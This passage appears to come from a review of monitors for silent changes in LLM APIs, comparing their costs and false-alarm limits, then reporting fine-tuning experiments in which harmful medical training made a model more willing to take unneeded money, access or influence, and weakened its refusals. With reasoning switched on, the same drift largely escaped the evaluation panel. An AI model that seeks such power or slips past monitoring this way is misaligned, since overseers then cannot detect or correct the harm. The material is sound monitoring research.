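| Monitor | Cost | Limit on false alarms | Confirmation of live findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing test | Two replies per prompt, often hundreds of prompts | Proven, at most 5% over any number of looks | Not applicable, because the team altered the models itself |
| AI Watchman | 3,121 texts per model and language in each round | People interpret charts of refusal rates | OpenAI had announced that GPT-5 would refuse less |
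| Log probability tracking | $0.14 a year for hourly checks | Threshold of 12 standard deviations, chosen by judgement | None |
| B3IT | $2.20 a year for hourly checks | Proven for one comparison; the live rule has a chosen threshold and waiting period | One change matches a provider's changelog |
| Stability Monitor | 800 requests per check | Combines p-values using e-values, but with an unstated threshold and a shared baseline | One provider confirmed a hardware change |

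Of the five, only the auditing test has a published proof that covers repeated looks, and it is also the only one without results from a live service.

Of the 45 changes that log probability tracking and B3IT flagged, only one matches a public announcement about the same endpoint. Together AI's changelog shows that on 29 January 2026 the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin notes that despite the public notice, the switch was silent for anyone whose software already used the old name. Two other B3IT alarms concerned copies of DeepSeek-V3-0324 at other hosts. Together AI had replaced that model too, so those hosts may have done the same.

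In the log probability tracking study, some of the providers were also contacted about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The lack of confirmation is therefore only weak evidence that the alarms were false.

Stability Monitor raised the only alarm that a provider confirmed directly. In December 2025, it flagged a change at Parasail, a hosting company, which said it had moved to a different hardware supplier after a machine failed. The alarm was correct, but the model's weights may not have changed.

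### Detected changes and changes that matter

A new hardware supplier or a different model can set off the same alarm. One log probability alarm seems to have been even less important, because the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change in how the software converts tokens into text. The three studies that looked for any kind of change did not measure whether refusals rose or accuracy fell after their alarms. By contrast, the extra refusals of harmless protein-design prompts in *RefusalBench* would affect a biologist directly.

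The opposite mistake is also possible, because a model can change substantially while its answers to a panel stay the same. Kaplan showed this by creating drift of known strength. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share that was subtly harmful. He then tested whether the model would decline money, access or influence that its task didn't require.

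Before measuring drift, Kaplan checked how often the method detected a difference where none existed. Each version of the model answered every prompt twice, and he compared the two sets of answers. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero for 2 of 40 versions, the number expected by chance. This result supports using the method for one planned comparison, but the check didn't test repeated looks.

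Qwen3.5-9B can write out its reasoning before it answers, and users can switch this off. The table shows how the share of acceptable answers changed, in percentage points, compared with a version trained only on correct medical advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
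| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the version trained on 75% harmful advice looked unchanged, even though the test had 80% power to detect a drop of about 3 points. With reasoning off, the rate of acceptable answers from the same weights was 30 points lower.

In a separate run at the 75% dose, just 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the drift, reducing the measured drift from 21 points to 5. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler also seemed to hide some of it, though that result is less certain. The model didn't appear to be concealing bad intentions, since fewer than 2% of replies contained harmful reasoning followed by an acceptable answer. One possible explanation is that the fine-tuning examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Another is that reasoning gives the original safety training more influence.

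Changes inside the model followed the share of harmful advice in the training data more closely. At 75% harmful advice, a measure of power-seeking based on the model's internal activity had moved 71% of the way to its value at 100%. But training on correct advice alone had moved the measure about twice as far as adding harmful advice did, without making the answers worse. Like a log probability alarm, the measure could detect that the model had changed but not whether it had become harmful.

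Refusals changed separately from the answers about money and influence. With reasoning off, training on correct medical advice alone reduced refusals of harmful requests by 31 percentage points. That comparison was unplanned, and the smallest change that the panel of 35 harmful requests could reliably detect was 11 to 23 points, depending on the versions compared.

These experiments show that a result of "no change" applies only to the settings tested. When the version trained on 75% harmful advice answered new medical questions, 2% of its answers were harmful with reasoning on and 42% with reasoning off. The experiments used two small open models and deliberate fine-tuning, so they don't show how often commercial updates cause hidden drift.
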